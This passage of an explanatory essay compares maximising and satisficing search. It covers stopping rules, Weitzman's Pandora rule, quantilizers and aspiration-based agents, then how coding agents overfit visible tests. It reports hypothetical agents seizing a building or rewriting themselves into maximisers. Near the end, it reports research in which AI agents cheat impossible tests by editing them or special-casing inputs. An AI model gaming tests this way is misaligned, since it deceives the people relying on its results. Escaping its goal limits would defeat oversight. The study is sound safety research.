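One of Armstrong's readers also argued that searching less can't make a bad result less likely, because a random part of the space has, on average, the same proportion of bad worlds as the whole. Armstrong replied that the danger depends on whether the batch contains even one siren or marketing world, not on the proportion, because that world will rank first. If one world in 10¹⁰⁰ is acceptable and one in 10¹²⁰ is a siren or marketing world, he would search about 10¹⁰² worlds. A batch of that size contains about 100 acceptable worlds on average and has only one chance in 10¹⁸ of containing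 a dangerous one.

Both were right, but about different rules. Let q be the share of exploits among all candidates and g the share of other candidates that pass. A search that maximises over N draws returns an exploit with probability

1 − (1 − q)ᴺ,

which grows with N. A search that stops at the first pass returns one with probability

q / (q + g),

which doesn't depend on the length of the search. In the decoy population with 121,000 candidates, this is 1 in 121, or 0.8%, compared with 56% for the best of 100,000. When Armstrong accepted the suggestion to take the first acceptable world, he moved to a rule for which the reader's proportions are what count.

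His figures are invented and favour his argument. If siren and marketing worlds were as common as acceptable ones, stopping at the first world that passes the test would return a bad one half the time, and a batch large enough to contain acceptable worlds would probably contain bad ones too.

### The general condition

Iyengar gives an exact formula for best-of-N that covers all these cases. Divide the scores into bands from lowest to highest. Let R(b) be the chance that a draw scores in band b or lower, with R = 0 below the lowest band, and let precision(b) be the share of candidates in band b that are right. If the search breaks ties at random, then

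success = Σ [R(b)ᴺ − R(b − 1)ᴺ] × precision(b).

The term in square brackets is the chance that the highest of the N scores falls in band b. This happens when all N draws score in band b or lower and at least one scores in band b. As N grows, this chance approaches 1 for the top band and 0 for the others, so the chance of success approaches the precision of the top band. For a continuous score, it approaches the limit of the precision as the score nears the top of its range, if that limit exists.

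Stopping at the first answer above a pass mark does better than a long maximising search when the average precision above the mark is higher than the precision in the top band. The average weights each band by how often the generator produces it. In the decoy population, precision is 100/120 in the 0.9 band and zero in the top band, so the average is 100/121 and stopping does better. If precision keeps rising with the score, maximising does better. If it falls everywhere above the mark, stopping does better. If it rises and then falls, the result depends on where the mark is set.

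Iyengar compared stopping at good enough with maximising on three sets of tasks and found that neither was better on all three. In his tests of an AI agent that repaired software faults, a language model estimated the chance that each patch was right. With two or more attempts, submitting the patch with the highest estimate did better than stopping once a patch reached a pass mark, for every pass mark he tried.

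Iyengar used a score that combines many weaker checkers. On 500 problems from the MATH dataset, the highest-scoring answer was right 86–93% of the time, compared with about 81% for accepting answers that AI judges approved. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the highest-scoring answer was right only about 43% of the time, compared with 46–49% for a single call to an AI judge. These comparisons don't isolate the stopping rule, because the combined score and the judges also differ in accuracy. They do show that a score can be good enough to maximise on one kind of problem and not on another, and Iyengar recommends measuring this on a small set of problems with known answers.

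### Where to set the pass mark

The highest pass mark isn't always the safest. In the previous section's example with normally distributed scores, half the answers are right. Right answers score 2 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and wrong ones score 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5. These are the results for a search that continues until an answer scores above the mark.

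| Pass mark | Average number of draws | Chance that the answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4 | 66% |
| 2 | 3.4 | 85% |
| 3 | 11 | 87% |
| 4 | 75 | 86% |
| 5 | 1,100 | 76% |
| 6 | 32,000 | 50% |
| 7 | 1.1 million | 16% |

Raising the pass mark from 0 to 3 rejects 95% of the wrong answers that passed before, and 84% of the right ones. Beyond 3, each increase rejects a larger share of the remaining right answers than of the remaining wrong ones, because the wrong answers' scores are more spread out. At a mark of 6, half of the answers that pass are wrong, which is no better than taking the first draw. A stricter standard can therefore make a terrible world more likely, which one reader of Armstrong's post found counter-intuitive. This happens whenever the share of passing answers that are right falls as the mark rises.

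With a mark of 3, the first-pass rule does about as well as the best batch size, 30, and needs about a third as many draws on average. This advantage disappears if the searcher has only a few attempts. Given ten draws, best-of-10 is right 86% of the time. The first-pass rule is right 82% of the time with a mark of 2, which is close to the best any mark can do with ten draws, but only 54% of the time with a mark of 3, because 39% of those searches find nothing that passes. Maximising always returns an answer, and a batch of ten seldom includes one of the very high scores that are usually wrong. This may partly explain why maximising did so well on the software faults, where Iyengar allowed at most 16 attempts.

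The number of attempts also affected which pass mark was best for those faults. Iyengar used known outcomes on half of them to choose a mark for each number of attempts, then tested those choices on the other half. The chosen settings were no check for one attempt, a lenient mark for two, and a stricter one for four or more. On average, they solved 0.3 percentage points fewer faults than the best choice in hindsight, compared with 2.6 points fewer for always using a mark of 0.5 and 3.6 points fewer for never checking.

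To choose well, the method had to allow for differences between tasks. The AI judge was more lenient on easy faults than on hard ones. A version that assumed the same error rates everywhere chose the strictest mark for 16 attempts and ended up 2.4 points below the best choice.

A single passing mark can be too strict for one task and too lenient for another, even if the judge ranks each task's candidates well. Maximising avoids this problem because it compares only candidates for the same task. A searcher who stops at good enough may need a separate mark for each task, and she has to set it before she knows how that task's scores are distributed.

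### When each draw costs something

Even if the score is exactly right, a searcher may want to stop early because searching costs time or money. The economist Martin Weitzman studied this in the late 1970s as the *Pandora's box problem*. A searcher faces closed boxes with random rewards, pays to open each one, and can keep one reward. Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, use the version in which there is no limit on the number of boxes and all have the same cost c and the same distribution of rewards. The best rule is to find the value τ at which the expected gain from one more box equals its cost,

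E[max(v − τ, 0)] = c,

where v is the reward in the next box, and to stop at the first reward of at least τ.

Suppose each box costs 2 to open and holds a reward that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. If a searcher's best reward so far is τ, the next box improves on it with probability (100 − τ)/100, by (100 − τ)/2 on average. The expected gain is therefore (100 − τ)²/200, which equals the cost of 2 when τ is 80, so she stops once she finds a reward of at least 80. On average she opens five boxes, receives 90 and pays 10, for a net payoff of 80. If she had to fix the number of boxes in advance, she would do best with six, for an average net payoff of 73.7. The adaptive rule does better because she can stop as soon as she finds a high reward and keep searching if she hasn't.

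The threshold depends on the whole distribution of rewards. For exponentially distributed rewards, which have no upper limit, it is the mean times log(mean/cost). With the same mean of 50 and cost of 2, the threshold is 161 and the search takes 25 boxes on average, because opening more boxes has a better chance of producing a very large reward.

Weitzman's rule is meant to maximise the reward minus the cost of searching, though it looks like satisficing. As the cost of each draw falls, the threshold rises towards the highest possible reward. If the score is wrong for the highest-scoring answers, lower search costs can make the result worse. Suppose the searcher applies the rule to a proxy score that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The score equals the true value up to 95, but any answer scoring above 95 is worthless.

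| Cost per draw | Stop at a score of | Average number of draws | Net payoff according to the score | True net payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80 | 5 | 80 | 56 |
| 0.5 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 41 |
| 0.02 | 98 | 50 | 98 | −1 |

A quarter of the accepted candidates are worthless when each draw costs 2, and all of them are when each draw costs 0.02. The rule balances the cost of searching against the gain in score but does not account for the score no longer tracking the value, so high search costs protect the searcher here only by accident.

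Kalayci and colleagues adapted the rule to language models, where each generated response is a box and a reward model's score is the reward. The distribution of rewards is unknown and differs between prompts, so their algorithm estimates it from the responses so far. It measures quality against an estimate of the reward that only 1% of responses to that prompt would exceed. A response that reaches this benchmark counts as fully acceptable and gets 1. One that falls short gets partial credit, such as 0.54 for a response one point below the benchmark. The algorithm stops when the best response so far reaches a cautious upper estimate of Weitzman's threshold.

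The tests used 200 prompts, four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and two reward models, with 960 responses for each combination. The algorithm needed 15–35% fewer responses than best-of-N to reach the same average level of acceptability, and it saved more at stricter targets. When both methods had the same average budget, the algorithm's chosen response got the higher reward in more than 54% of comparisons for most cost settings, counting ties as half a win. The advantage is modest, but users don't have to choose N in advance.

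The savings can also go to harder tasks. In simulations on programming-competition problems, Iyengar stopped work on each problem at the first program to pass its visible tests and spent the remaining budget on unsolved problems. This raised the share of problems solved by about half a percentage point on average, compared with giving every problem the same budget. Iyengar says the gain was small because no model ever solved most of the problems and the tests rarely passed a wrong program, which left little budget to move. A laxer test would free more budget, but partly by ending work on problems where a wrong program had passed.

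Kalayci and colleagues judged every response by the same reward model that had chosen it, so their results are evidence that the search is more efficient, but not that the answers are better. Their benchmark does limit how far the search goes, because responses beyond the top 1% earn no extra credit. The algorithm wouldn't keep searching for a one-in-a-million response even if generating responses took no compute. But a bad response that the reward model overrates enough to reach the top 1% still ends the search and counts as a success.

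## Can an agent be built that is content with enough?

When a search returns a program or a summary, a person takes the next step. An agent carries out the actions it chooses, so a false pass can do harm before anyone inspects it. Unlike such a search, an agent can also recheck its work, rewrite its own code or build other agents, and the effects may last long after it has reached its goal.

Theorists usually describe an agent's goal with a *utility function*, which assigns a number to every outcome. The *expected utility* of an action is the average of these numbers, weighted by how likely each outcome is. A maximiser takes the action with the highest expected utility.

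### Two agents called satisficers

Simon's word "satisficer" now covers two kinds of agent. A *capped maximiser* takes the action with the highest expected utility, but its utility function stops rising at some level. A *threshold satisficer* has an uncapped utility function and accepts any action whose expected utility reaches a set level.

*Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011) illustrates the difference with an agent whose utility is the number of paperclips it makes and whose level is nine. A threshold satisficer is content once it is 90% sure that it has made ten paperclips, while a capped maximiser may keep counting them obsessively. Suppose the agent has these four plans.

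| Plan | Expected paperclips | Expected value with a cap of nine |
|---|---|---|
| Start a machine that makes ten paperclips 90% of the time and otherwise none | 9 | 8.1 |
| Keep a second machine ready, which raises the chance of ten to 99% | 9.9 | 8.91 |
| Also take over the building so that nobody can interfere, which raises it to 99.99% | 9.999 | 8.9991 |
| Take a gamble with a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips | 10 | almost 0 |

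An agent whose utility is capped at nine paperclips still takes over the building, because doing so makes it more certain that it has nine. A tenth paperclip would add nothing, but extra certainty always increases its expected utility, and no agent in the real world is ever completely certain. A penalty for effort would make the agent stop sooner, but the designer would then have to set a penalty for every side effect that matters.

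The threshold satisficer has no reason to prefer or avoid the takeover, because all four plans reach nine. It would also accept the gamble, which comes from one of Armstrong's readers, even though the gamble almost certainly produces nothing. The reader thought the capped version was closer to what people mean by satisficing.

Armstrong also considered requiring the expectation to stay above the level from then on. An agent with that rule could blind itself or switch itself off as soon as its expectation reached the level, because the expectation can't fall without new information.

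### Would a satisficer rewrite itself?

Armstrong's 2011 argument concerns threshold satisficers that can change their own code. If an agent becomes a maximiser, it will always make the decision with the highest expected utility. If it stays a satisficer, it will sometimes make a different one. So

E[U if the agent maximises U] ≥ E[U if the agent satisfices U],

unless other agents penalise it for being a maximiser. A satisficer with a complicated plan for reaching its level could therefore turn itself into a maximiser and let the maximiser carry out the plan. If rewriting itself is easy, this may be the simplest way to succeed. Armstrong concluded that satisficers are probably as dangerous as maximisers unless their designers manage to ban every version of this trick.

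One reader asked why an agent that expected to reach its level anyway wouldn't stay as it was. Armstrong replied that the agent might not reach its level as a satisficer but would as a maximiser. Another reader gave an example. Sally, a satisficer with a level of nine paperclips, goes on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, she can take nine, or refuse them and get ten. Sally knows that she will accept the nine, because nine is enough, so her expectation before the toss is (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5. A maximiser would hold out for ten and expect (8 + 10)/2 = 9, so Sally has to become a maximiser to reach her level.

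The example depends on Sally making one decision at a time. If she could choose a complete plan before the toss and stick to it, she would plan to refuse the nine and wouldn't need to rewrite anything. She would still behave like a maximiser here, because no other plan reaches an expectation of nine. If her level were 8.5, either plan would do. A capped maximiser with a cap of nine also has no reason to change, since it gets 8.5 whichever prize it takes.

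Some readers objected to the definition. One argued that an agent's utility function should already include being satisfied, so the agent would have nothing to gain by becoming a maximiser of something else. Armstrong answered that such an agent is a maximiser with a bounded utility function. He also said the disagreement was about words, which is right, but the table shows that the choice of definition matters in practice.

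The argument shows that turning into a maximiser is acceptable to a threshold satisficer whenever its level is within reach, because a maximiser with the same abilities would reach that level too. The inequality doesn't show that satisficers want to become maximisers, since a threshold satisficer gains nothing by its own standard from going above its level. Building a separate maximiser as an assistant is acceptable to it for the same reason. A reader pointed out that such an assistant might carry on unsupervised after the satisficer was satisfied.

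### When anything that is enough will do

A more basic problem remains, which one of the 2011 comments raised. The definition of a satisficer doesn't determine what it does when it has two ways of reaching its level. Suppose a machine makes ten paperclips at the press of a button. An agent with a level of nine could press the button and stop, press it and then buy up the steel industry, or build a paperclip maximiser and have it press the button. In 2015 Armstrong himself came to regard this as the real problem with satisficers. If a designer wants the agent to do the minimum necessary, she has to define "minimum" and build it in.

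An agent content with enough takes the first option that passes, so whether it chooses something ordinary, as people usually hope, depends on the order in which it considers its options. The level that counts as enough doesn't affect that order.

The philosopher Ben Bradley made a related objection to satisficing as a moral theory in *Against Satisficing Consequentialism* (2006). A theory that requires only a good enough outcome permits people to choose a worse option for no reason, and even to prevent a better outcome. Suppose saving eight patients counts as enough, and a doctor could save ten without any extra sacrifice. The theory would permit her to save only eight, and to stop a colleague from saving the other two.

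Bradley's objection is strongest when the measure is right, because then any loss on the measure is a real loss. When the measure is a proxy, an agent can have good reason to turn down the highest-scoring action, since its score may be an error. But a bare threshold still allows that action, and it lets the agent give up real value as readily as false value. To do better, a designer has to constrain how the agent chooses among acceptable actions.

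### Adding an upper limit

One option is to give the agent an upper bound on expected utility as well as a lower one. Armstrong (2017), in *Not all non-maximisers become maximisers*, describes a doubly bounded satisficer, which acts so that its expected utility falls between the two. It generally won't turn itself into a maximiser of the same utility, because that could take its expected utility above the upper bound.

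An agent that aims for a target payoff can still behave oddly. In Armstrong's example, a random process draws two numbers between 0 and 1, and the agent sees both and takes one as its payoff. If the target is an average payoff in a narrow range around 1/2, the agent can choose at random. If the range is around 2/3, it should always take the larger number, as a maximiser would. Other targets require policies that don't correspond to maximising any natural utility function, such as taking the larger number if both are above 1/2 and otherwise choosing at random. The average payoff of that policy is 25/48. Armstrong gives 19/48, which is less than choosing at random would give, apparently because the calculation uses 1/3 instead of 5/6 as the average of the larger number when both are above 1/2.

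An agent like this may also avoid information. Suppose it chooses between two numbers and aims for an average of about 1/2, but can't help taking the larger one whenever it sees both. If it looked, it would average 2/3, so it does better by its own standard if it doesn't look.

An upper bound on the average doesn't rule out extreme actions either. *Agents that don't become maximisers* (2017), a companion post, notes that a similar design still allows a random mixture of an extreme policy and an inefficient one. Suppose one policy strips a town of its metal to make 90,000 paperclips, and another makes none. An agent that follows the first with probability 1 in 10,000, and otherwise follows the second, makes nine paperclips on average. That average is within a range of eight to ten, but the agent still has a small chance of wrecking the town.

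### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers* (2016) instead proposes limiting how much more likely the agent can make any action than it is under a *base distribution*. This distribution assigns each action a probability, such as how likely a person would be to take it. A q-quantilizer ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top-ranked ones that make up a share q of the base probability, and draws one at random in proportion to the base probabilities. With q = 1 it imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches zero it approaches the best action that the base distribution can produce. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of the work, describes a quantilizer based on human actions as a compromise between a human and a maximiser.

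The safety guarantee has a short proof. Let b(a) be the base probability of action a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer takes it. An action in the top share gets b(a)/q, because the quantilizer spreads a total probability of 1 over actions that had a total of q. An action below the cut-off gets zero, and one that straddles it gets something in between. So for every action,

Q(a) ≤ b(a)/q.

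Now let h(a) be any harm that the utility function leaves out, with h(a) at least zero. Multiplying both sides by h(a) and adding up over all actions gives

expected harm under Q ≤ (expected harm under the base distribution)/q.

With q = 0.01, expected harm is at most 100 times that of the base, and this limit holds even if the designer doesn't know what the harm is.

Suppose the base distribution is a million equally likely plans that people have used before. Ten of them each do £1 million of damage that the score does not measure, and the rest do none. A random plan does £10 of damage on average. A 0.01-quantilizer picks at random from the 10,000 plans with the highest scores. In the worst case, all ten damaging plans are among them, and the expected damage is £1,000. If damage and score are unrelated, the expected damage stays at about £10. A maximiser does £1 million of damage if a damaging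 plan has the top score.

| q | Plans the quantilizer picks from | Highest possible chance of damage | Share of plans that the chosen plan outscores, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 95% |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 99.5% |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 99.95% |
| 0.00001 | 10 | certain | 99.9995% |

Most of the gain in rank comes early, while each further step multiplies the possible harm by ten or more. But rank isn't the same as value, and if the best plans are far better than the merely good ones, the later steps may be worth much more than the last column suggests.

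A first-pass search is a quantilizer if it draws from the base distribution and exactly a share q of draws reach its pass mark. For q = 0.01, it needs 100 draws on average. Taking the best of 100 draws also makes no plan more than about 100 times as likely as it is under the base distribution, but the plan it picks outscores only 99.0% of plans on average, compared with 99.5% for the quantilizer.

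No rule with the same guarantee can achieve higher expected utility than a quantilizer. If a rule made some action more than 1/q times as likely as in the base distribution, and all the harm came from that action, the expected harm would exceed the limit. To stay within the limit wherever the harm lies, a rule must therefore keep each action's probability at or below b(a)/q, where b(a) is its probability in the base distribution. A quantilizer maximizes expected utility under this constraint by starting with the best action and giving each action as much probability as allowed until the total reaches 1.

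This is a stronger restriction than a limit on KL divergence. In the earlier example of a heavy-tailed score, a tiny divergence was enough to make an extremely rare kind of answer a billion times as likely. A 0.01-quantilizer could make it at most 100 times as likely.

Quantilizers also avoid Armstrong's problem of self-modification, provided the base distribution rarely includes it. MIRI points out that maximising can be a good way to satisfice but not an effective way to quantilize. If one plan in a billion involves building a maximiser, a 0.01-quantilizer chooses such a plan with a probability of at most one in 10 million, whereas a threshold satisficer has no comparable limit.

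### Where the guarantee runs out

A limit of 100 times the base harm is useful only if the base harm is small. If one human plan in 100 did serious damage and these were the plans with the highest scores, a 0.01-quantilizer would do serious damage every time. The designer also has to specify the base distribution. A model trained to imitate people may produce dangerous plans more often than people do, and the limit would then be 100 times the harm from the model's plans.

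The proof also assumes that the utility function leaves out only harm. *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines what happens when it leaves out benefits as well. Suppose 99% of ordinary actions have a hidden benefit of 1, and the other 1% have a hidden harm of 99. The hidden effects average zero over the base distribution, so it looks harmless. But if the harmful actions have the highest scores, a 0.01-quantilizer always picks one of them and causes a hidden harm of 99. Carey proves that a weaker guarantee holds if hidden benefits have a known upper limit. The bound on losses then depends on that limit.

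If hidden benefits and costs can both be unlimited, only pure imitation has a guarantee. If costs are limited but benefits aren't, either imitation or maximising has the best guarantee, depending on the numbers. In *When to use quantilization*, a post from the same year, Carey suggests treating a fully general, autonomous task as having unlimited benefits and costs, because ordinary actions can have large and complex consequences. A quantilizer may suit narrower tasks if doing somewhat better than a person is enough and people have conveyed everything important in either the score or their own behaviour.

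Repeated choices weaken the guarantee in a different way. Suppose an agent makes 20 choices in a row between two options, and people choose each option half the time. One particular sequence causes a disaster, and people would produce it about once in a million attempts. A 0.5-quantilizer that makes each choice separately always takes the option with the higher score. If that option is the next step in the disastrous sequence every time, the quantilizer always causes the disaster, even though it is never more than twice as likely as people to make any single choice.

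A quantilizer that ranks whole sequences and draws one from the top half has at most a one-in-500,000 chance of causing the disaster. But it has to plan the entire sequence in advance. If the harms from separate choices add up, quantilizing each choice separately is safe, because each does at most 1/q times its usual harm, and so the total harm is also at most 1/q times its usual amount. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* uses an assumption like this. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a standard model of an agent that makes a series of choices, each of which affects the situation it faces next. The post replaces the arbitrary hidden harm with a hidden penalty in the reward at each step, and gives an algorithm that finds the best policy in polynomial time. In the 20-choice example, the penalty could reflect the disaster only if the description of each situation recorded the earlier choices.

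The limit on unlikely actions applies to good ones too. If a brilliant plan has a base probability of one in a million, a 0.01-quantilizer chooses it at most once in 10,000 decisions. Giving the plan an even chance requires q = 0.000002, which allows up to 500,000 times the expected harm of the base distribution. A quantilizer can therefore improve on what people usually do, but to reliably find something they almost never do, it needs either a better base distribution or a q so small that most of its protection is lost.

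A quantilizer also keeps the top of the ranking, where the previous sections found the worst errors. The online discussion *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?* explains that quantilizing is the best response to one particular assumption about how far the proxy can be from the true utility. Under a different assumption, where the proxy gets worse faster, it can be better to exclude the top as well. The previous section's first decoy population had a single exploit, and excluding it raises the chance of an intended answer by less than one percentage point. The difference would be much bigger if exploits were common.

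### Quantilizers in three simulated tasks

Carey tested quantilizers on three standard computer simulations, changing the reward so that maximising it led to bad behaviour. The base distribution was people's recorded attempts at each task. To build a quantilizer, he kept the attempts with the highest proxy scores and trained a neural network to imitate them. He compared it with a network that imitated all the attempts and with a reinforcement learning agent trained to maximise the proxy.

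| Task | Recorded attempts | Proxy score | What the maximiser did | Quantilizers compared with imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | How far to the right the car is | Stayed on the right-hand hill instead of driving to the finish | Somewhat worse |
| Hopper | 3,835 | How far a simulated robot leans forward | Leaned forward and fell over | Much better with q = 0.01, and little different with larger values |
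| Video Pinball | 380 | The score in the game | Trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it can bounce for ever | Somewhat worse |

The quantilizers had better true performance than the maximiser in all three tasks. But imitation alone also avoids most of the problems with maximising, so comparing the quantilizers with imitation is a better test of whether quantilizing adds anything. They clearly outperformed imitation in only one task. Carey writes in the abstract that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks, which overstates these mixed results.

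The results don't match the theory closely either. Pinball is the only one of the three tasks where the guarantee applies, because trapping the ball can only lower the true score, but the quantilizers did best in Hopper. Carey notes that a trained network only approximates the distribution it should draw from, so it can do worse than the guarantee. The network may also have had too few examples to train on, since the top 1% of 380 pinball games is about four games.

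These small experiments used simple networks and five training runs per quantilizer, so they are weak evidence about whether the method would work in a capable agent. LessWrong's *Quantilization* (2024), a reference page on a forum where much of this work first appeared, still describes a quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

### Aiming for a range

A quantilizer needs a trustworthy base distribution. Another line of work extends the earlier idea of a target range to several measures. In 2011, one of Armstrong's readers suggested that an agent wanting enough of several things couldn't just maximise one, because it might run short of another. Armstrong replied that the agent could combine the requirements into one by subtracting the required level from each measure and considering only the lowest result. This is stricter than requiring enough of each thing on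 average. Suppose the agent needs ten apples and ten bananas, and a coin toss decides whether it gets 20 apples or 20 bananas. It gets ten of each on average, but it always ends up ten short of one of them.

The reader also thought that bad side effects become less likely as the list of requirements grows, because anything left off the list is more likely to be connected to something on it. This is plausible but not certain, since a builder given requirements for floor space, windows and roof height may still neglect the insulation.

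*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) gives an algorithm for an agent that is content with enough. The user chooses what to measure and specifies an *aspiration*, the set of expected totals that would be acceptable. In one of the paper's examples, a shopper wants ten apples or oranges, in any combination, for at most €1 each. The shopper doesn't have to decide how many apples an orange is worth. The set has to be convex, meaning that if two totals are acceptable, so is every total between them.

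The algorithm works in a model with a finite number of situations, where the agent never returns to a situation it has left and knows the probability of every result of every action. It first finds *reference policies*, one more than the number of measures. With a single measure, these are the policy with the lowest expected total and the one with the highest. The agent can reach any expected total in between by mixing the two at random. With two measures, three policies define a triangle of expected totals that it can reach.

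At each step, the agent selects one candidate action freely, by any method the designer likes, and one in the direction of each reference policy, to balance the free choice. For each candidate, it moves the target towards what the action can achieve and shrinks it if necessary to fit. It then assigns the candidates probabilities that keep the average within the original target and make the free choice as likely as possible.

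Suppose an agent has one hour left and wants an expected total of eight to ten paperclips. It can do nothing, run a small machine that makes five, or run a large machine that makes 20. If it favours the small machine, it still needs some chance of running the large one, because five is too few. It runs the small machine with probability 0.8 and the large one with probability 0.2, for an expected total of 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 20 = 8. A higher probability for the small machine would bring the expected total below eight.

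After acting, the agent sees which situation it is in and sets a new target. With one measure and a single target value, it keeps the target at the same relative position between the lowest and highest totals it can still reach. Suppose an action has an even chance of leading to a lucky situation, where the possible totals run from 0 to 40, or an unlucky one, where they run from 0 to 8. The expected totals after the action then run from 0 to 24. A target of 6 is a quarter of the way up that range, so the new target is 10 in the lucky situation and 2 in the unlucky one, which average to the original 6.

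The guarantee follows from repeating this reasoning. At every step, the agent's random choice and the chance results of its action average out to a value within the current target, so the expected total from the start is within the aspiration. The guarantee is exact if the model of the world is right and the reference policies can reach part of the aspiration. The computation at each step grows in proportion to the number of actions and polynomially with the number of measures. Dima and colleagues couldn't prove a limit on how long it takes to find the reference policies, but in tests on small random environments, the number of attempts seemed to grow in proportion to the number of measures.

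The aspiration can also be about the probabilities of events. A user could ask for at least a 95% chance that a house is warm by evening and at most a 1% chance of a fire. If the user sets only a minimum for a single measure, the agent starts as a threshold satisficer. As its target shrinks to fit later situations, it can also gain an upper limit, so it may avoid maximising in cases where an ordinary satisficer wouldn't.

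The guarantee covers averages, not individual outcomes. In the example with one hour left, the agent makes either five or 20 paperclips, never eight to ten. The guarantee also doesn't cover harm that the chosen measures leave out.

Dima and colleagues propose using the free choice to deal with some of this. The agent could prefer actions that make the total less variable, or ones similar to a default policy learned from people. It could also avoid situations with a high *disordering potential*, a measure of how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it malfunctioned or tried to. If each action has only one possible result, this is the natural logarithm of the number of different paths open to the agent, so ten remaining yes-or-no choices give ln 2¹⁰, or about 6.9. The agent would draw its action at random, with lower probabilities for actions that do badly on these criteria. They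 advise against simply picking the action that scores best on any of them, since that would bring back the problems of maximising.

The experiments concern computation and don't test whether the criteria prevent harm. Preliminary results suggest that reinforcement learning can find the reference policies for a single measure when the agent doesn't know the probabilities in advance. But some of the safety criteria require those probabilities, so the agent would have to learn them too.

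Unlike a quantilizer, an aspiration also gives no general limit on the chance of a bad action. If "build a paperclip maximiser" is among the agent's options, the agent can still choose it with some probability and balance it by doing little otherwise. How small that probability is depends on the safety criteria and the other available actions.

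## What changes when the searcher can study the test?

When candidates come from a fixed generator, a wrong one passes only by luck. A searcher who sees the test, or even just its verdicts, can change a rejected candidate until it passes. The chance of accepting a wrong candidate then depends on what the searcher sees and how she revises.

In the stairwell example, suppose the electrician considers only functions that treat all three switches alike. There are 16 of these, and two of them, parity and "exactly one up", pass the five-row test. If he draws blindly, he needs eight draws on average to find one that passes, and he has an even chance of ending with parity. One of the 15 wrong functions passes, so the false-pass rate is 6.7%.

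If he can see which rows failed and corrects each one separately, his second attempt always passes. But the three untested rows keep the outputs from his first function, so he ends with parity only one time in four. Of the 15 wrong functions he might start with, 12 (80%) lead to false passes.

He could use the same information better. If row 011 fails, he can infer that the light should be off whenever two switches are up, and correct rows 101 and 110 too. He then has an even chance of parity again, and still needs only two attempts. So seeing the test doesn't have to lower precision, though it does here when he fixes only the rows the test checks.

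Less detailed feedback can also be enough, such as the number of rows he has right. He can flip one output at a time and keep the changes that raise the number, whereas a bare "fail" doesn't show him what to change. Nine attempts are enough to pass, whichever of the 256 functions he starts with. They also reveal which three rows the test doesn't check, because flipping the outputs in those rows leaves the number unchanged.

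### Revising a patch after each verdict

*Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of loop on 449 real issues from Python projects. A language model wrote both a patch and a test from each issue's description. If the patch failed, the model saw the test and its results, then revised the patch, or occasionally the test, up to 15 times. The researchers then ran hidden tests, including those the project's developers had written for the real fix.

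| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| First patches that passed the generated test | 229 | 176 |
| Of these, failed the hidden tests | 50 (22%) | 58 (33%) |
| Patches that passed only after revision | 22 | 22 |
| Of these, failed the hidden tests | 14 (64%) | 13 (59%) |

In one case, the web framework Django displayed stored data in Python's notation instead of JSON, a standard data format. The generated test checked one ordinary value. The revised patch handled that value, but when data couldn't be converted to JSON, it displayed the data as if it were empty. A hidden test caught this.

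The jump from 22% to 64% doesn't measure the effect of revision alone. The revised patches all come from issues where the first patch failed. Those issues are probably harder or have worse tests, so even a blind search would return more false passes on them. The study has no comparison with fresh patches for the same issues, which would separate the two effects.

Ahmed and colleagues tried hiding information from the model. The table shows how many patches that passed after revision were correct and how many were false passes.

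| What the model saw | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: right / false | GPT-4o: right / false |
|---|---|---|
| The test and extra information, such as the line likely to be at fault | 8 / 14 | 9 / 13 |
| The extra information but not the test | 5 / 13 | 5 / 12 |
| Only that the patch had not yet passed | 6 / 8 | 5 / 11 |

Hiding everything reduced the number of false passes, but also the number of right patches. The share of false passes stayed between 57% and 72% throughout, and the groups were so small that the differences could be due to chance. The share was high even when the model saw almost nothing, which suggests that hard issues and poor tests explain much of the problem.

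Some of the errors were clearly in the generated tests, which rejected three first patches that passed the hidden tests. After revision, one of the three still passed the hidden tests and was counted among Claude's eight right patches, but the other two no longer passed. The loop's net gain was therefore five issues instead of eight. Ahmed and colleagues didn't work out how many of the false passes were due to faulty tests and how many to faulty code.

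The models also revised their patches against the developers' own tests. Only 13 of Claude's 223 passing patches (5.8%) and 22 of GPT-4o's 194 (11.3%) then broke something else. Studying a good test seems to do much less harm, although in this condition only the projects' older tests remained to catch mistakes. Both models are old by current standards.

### Tests that no right answer can pass

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, counted false passes without a second set of tests. They had a language model change the tests for programming tasks to contradict the written specification, either by altering one expected value or by adding a check that conflicts with an existing one. A program that follows the specification always fails, so every pass is a false pass. Zhong and colleagues call such a pass cheating, because the instructions told the agent to stop and report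 a faulty test instead of working around it.

GPT-5, which did best on the original tasks, passed 76% of the tasks from real software projects when the researchers altered one value, and 54% when they added a conflicting check instead. On single-file competition problems with one altered value, it passed only 2.9%. Agents edited the tests, wrote special cases for the tested inputs, or changed how the program compares values.

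Visible tests make it easier to pass without finding the intended answer. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) reuses the competition problems and reports that 86 of 103 have tests made up entirely of simple equality checks, each of which reveals an input and its required output.

Zhong and colleagues also changed what the agents saw and were allowed to do.

- **Feedback:** Letting agents submit several times, with feedback after each failure, raised the average cheating rate on the conflicting software tasks from 33% to 38%. It also raised the share of original tasks solved from 80% to 83%.
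- **Access to the tests:** Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, but agents solved fewer of the original tasks. Making the tests read-only prevented edits but not special cases.
- **Instructions:** On competition problems with a conflicting check, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under loose instructions and 1% under the strictest.
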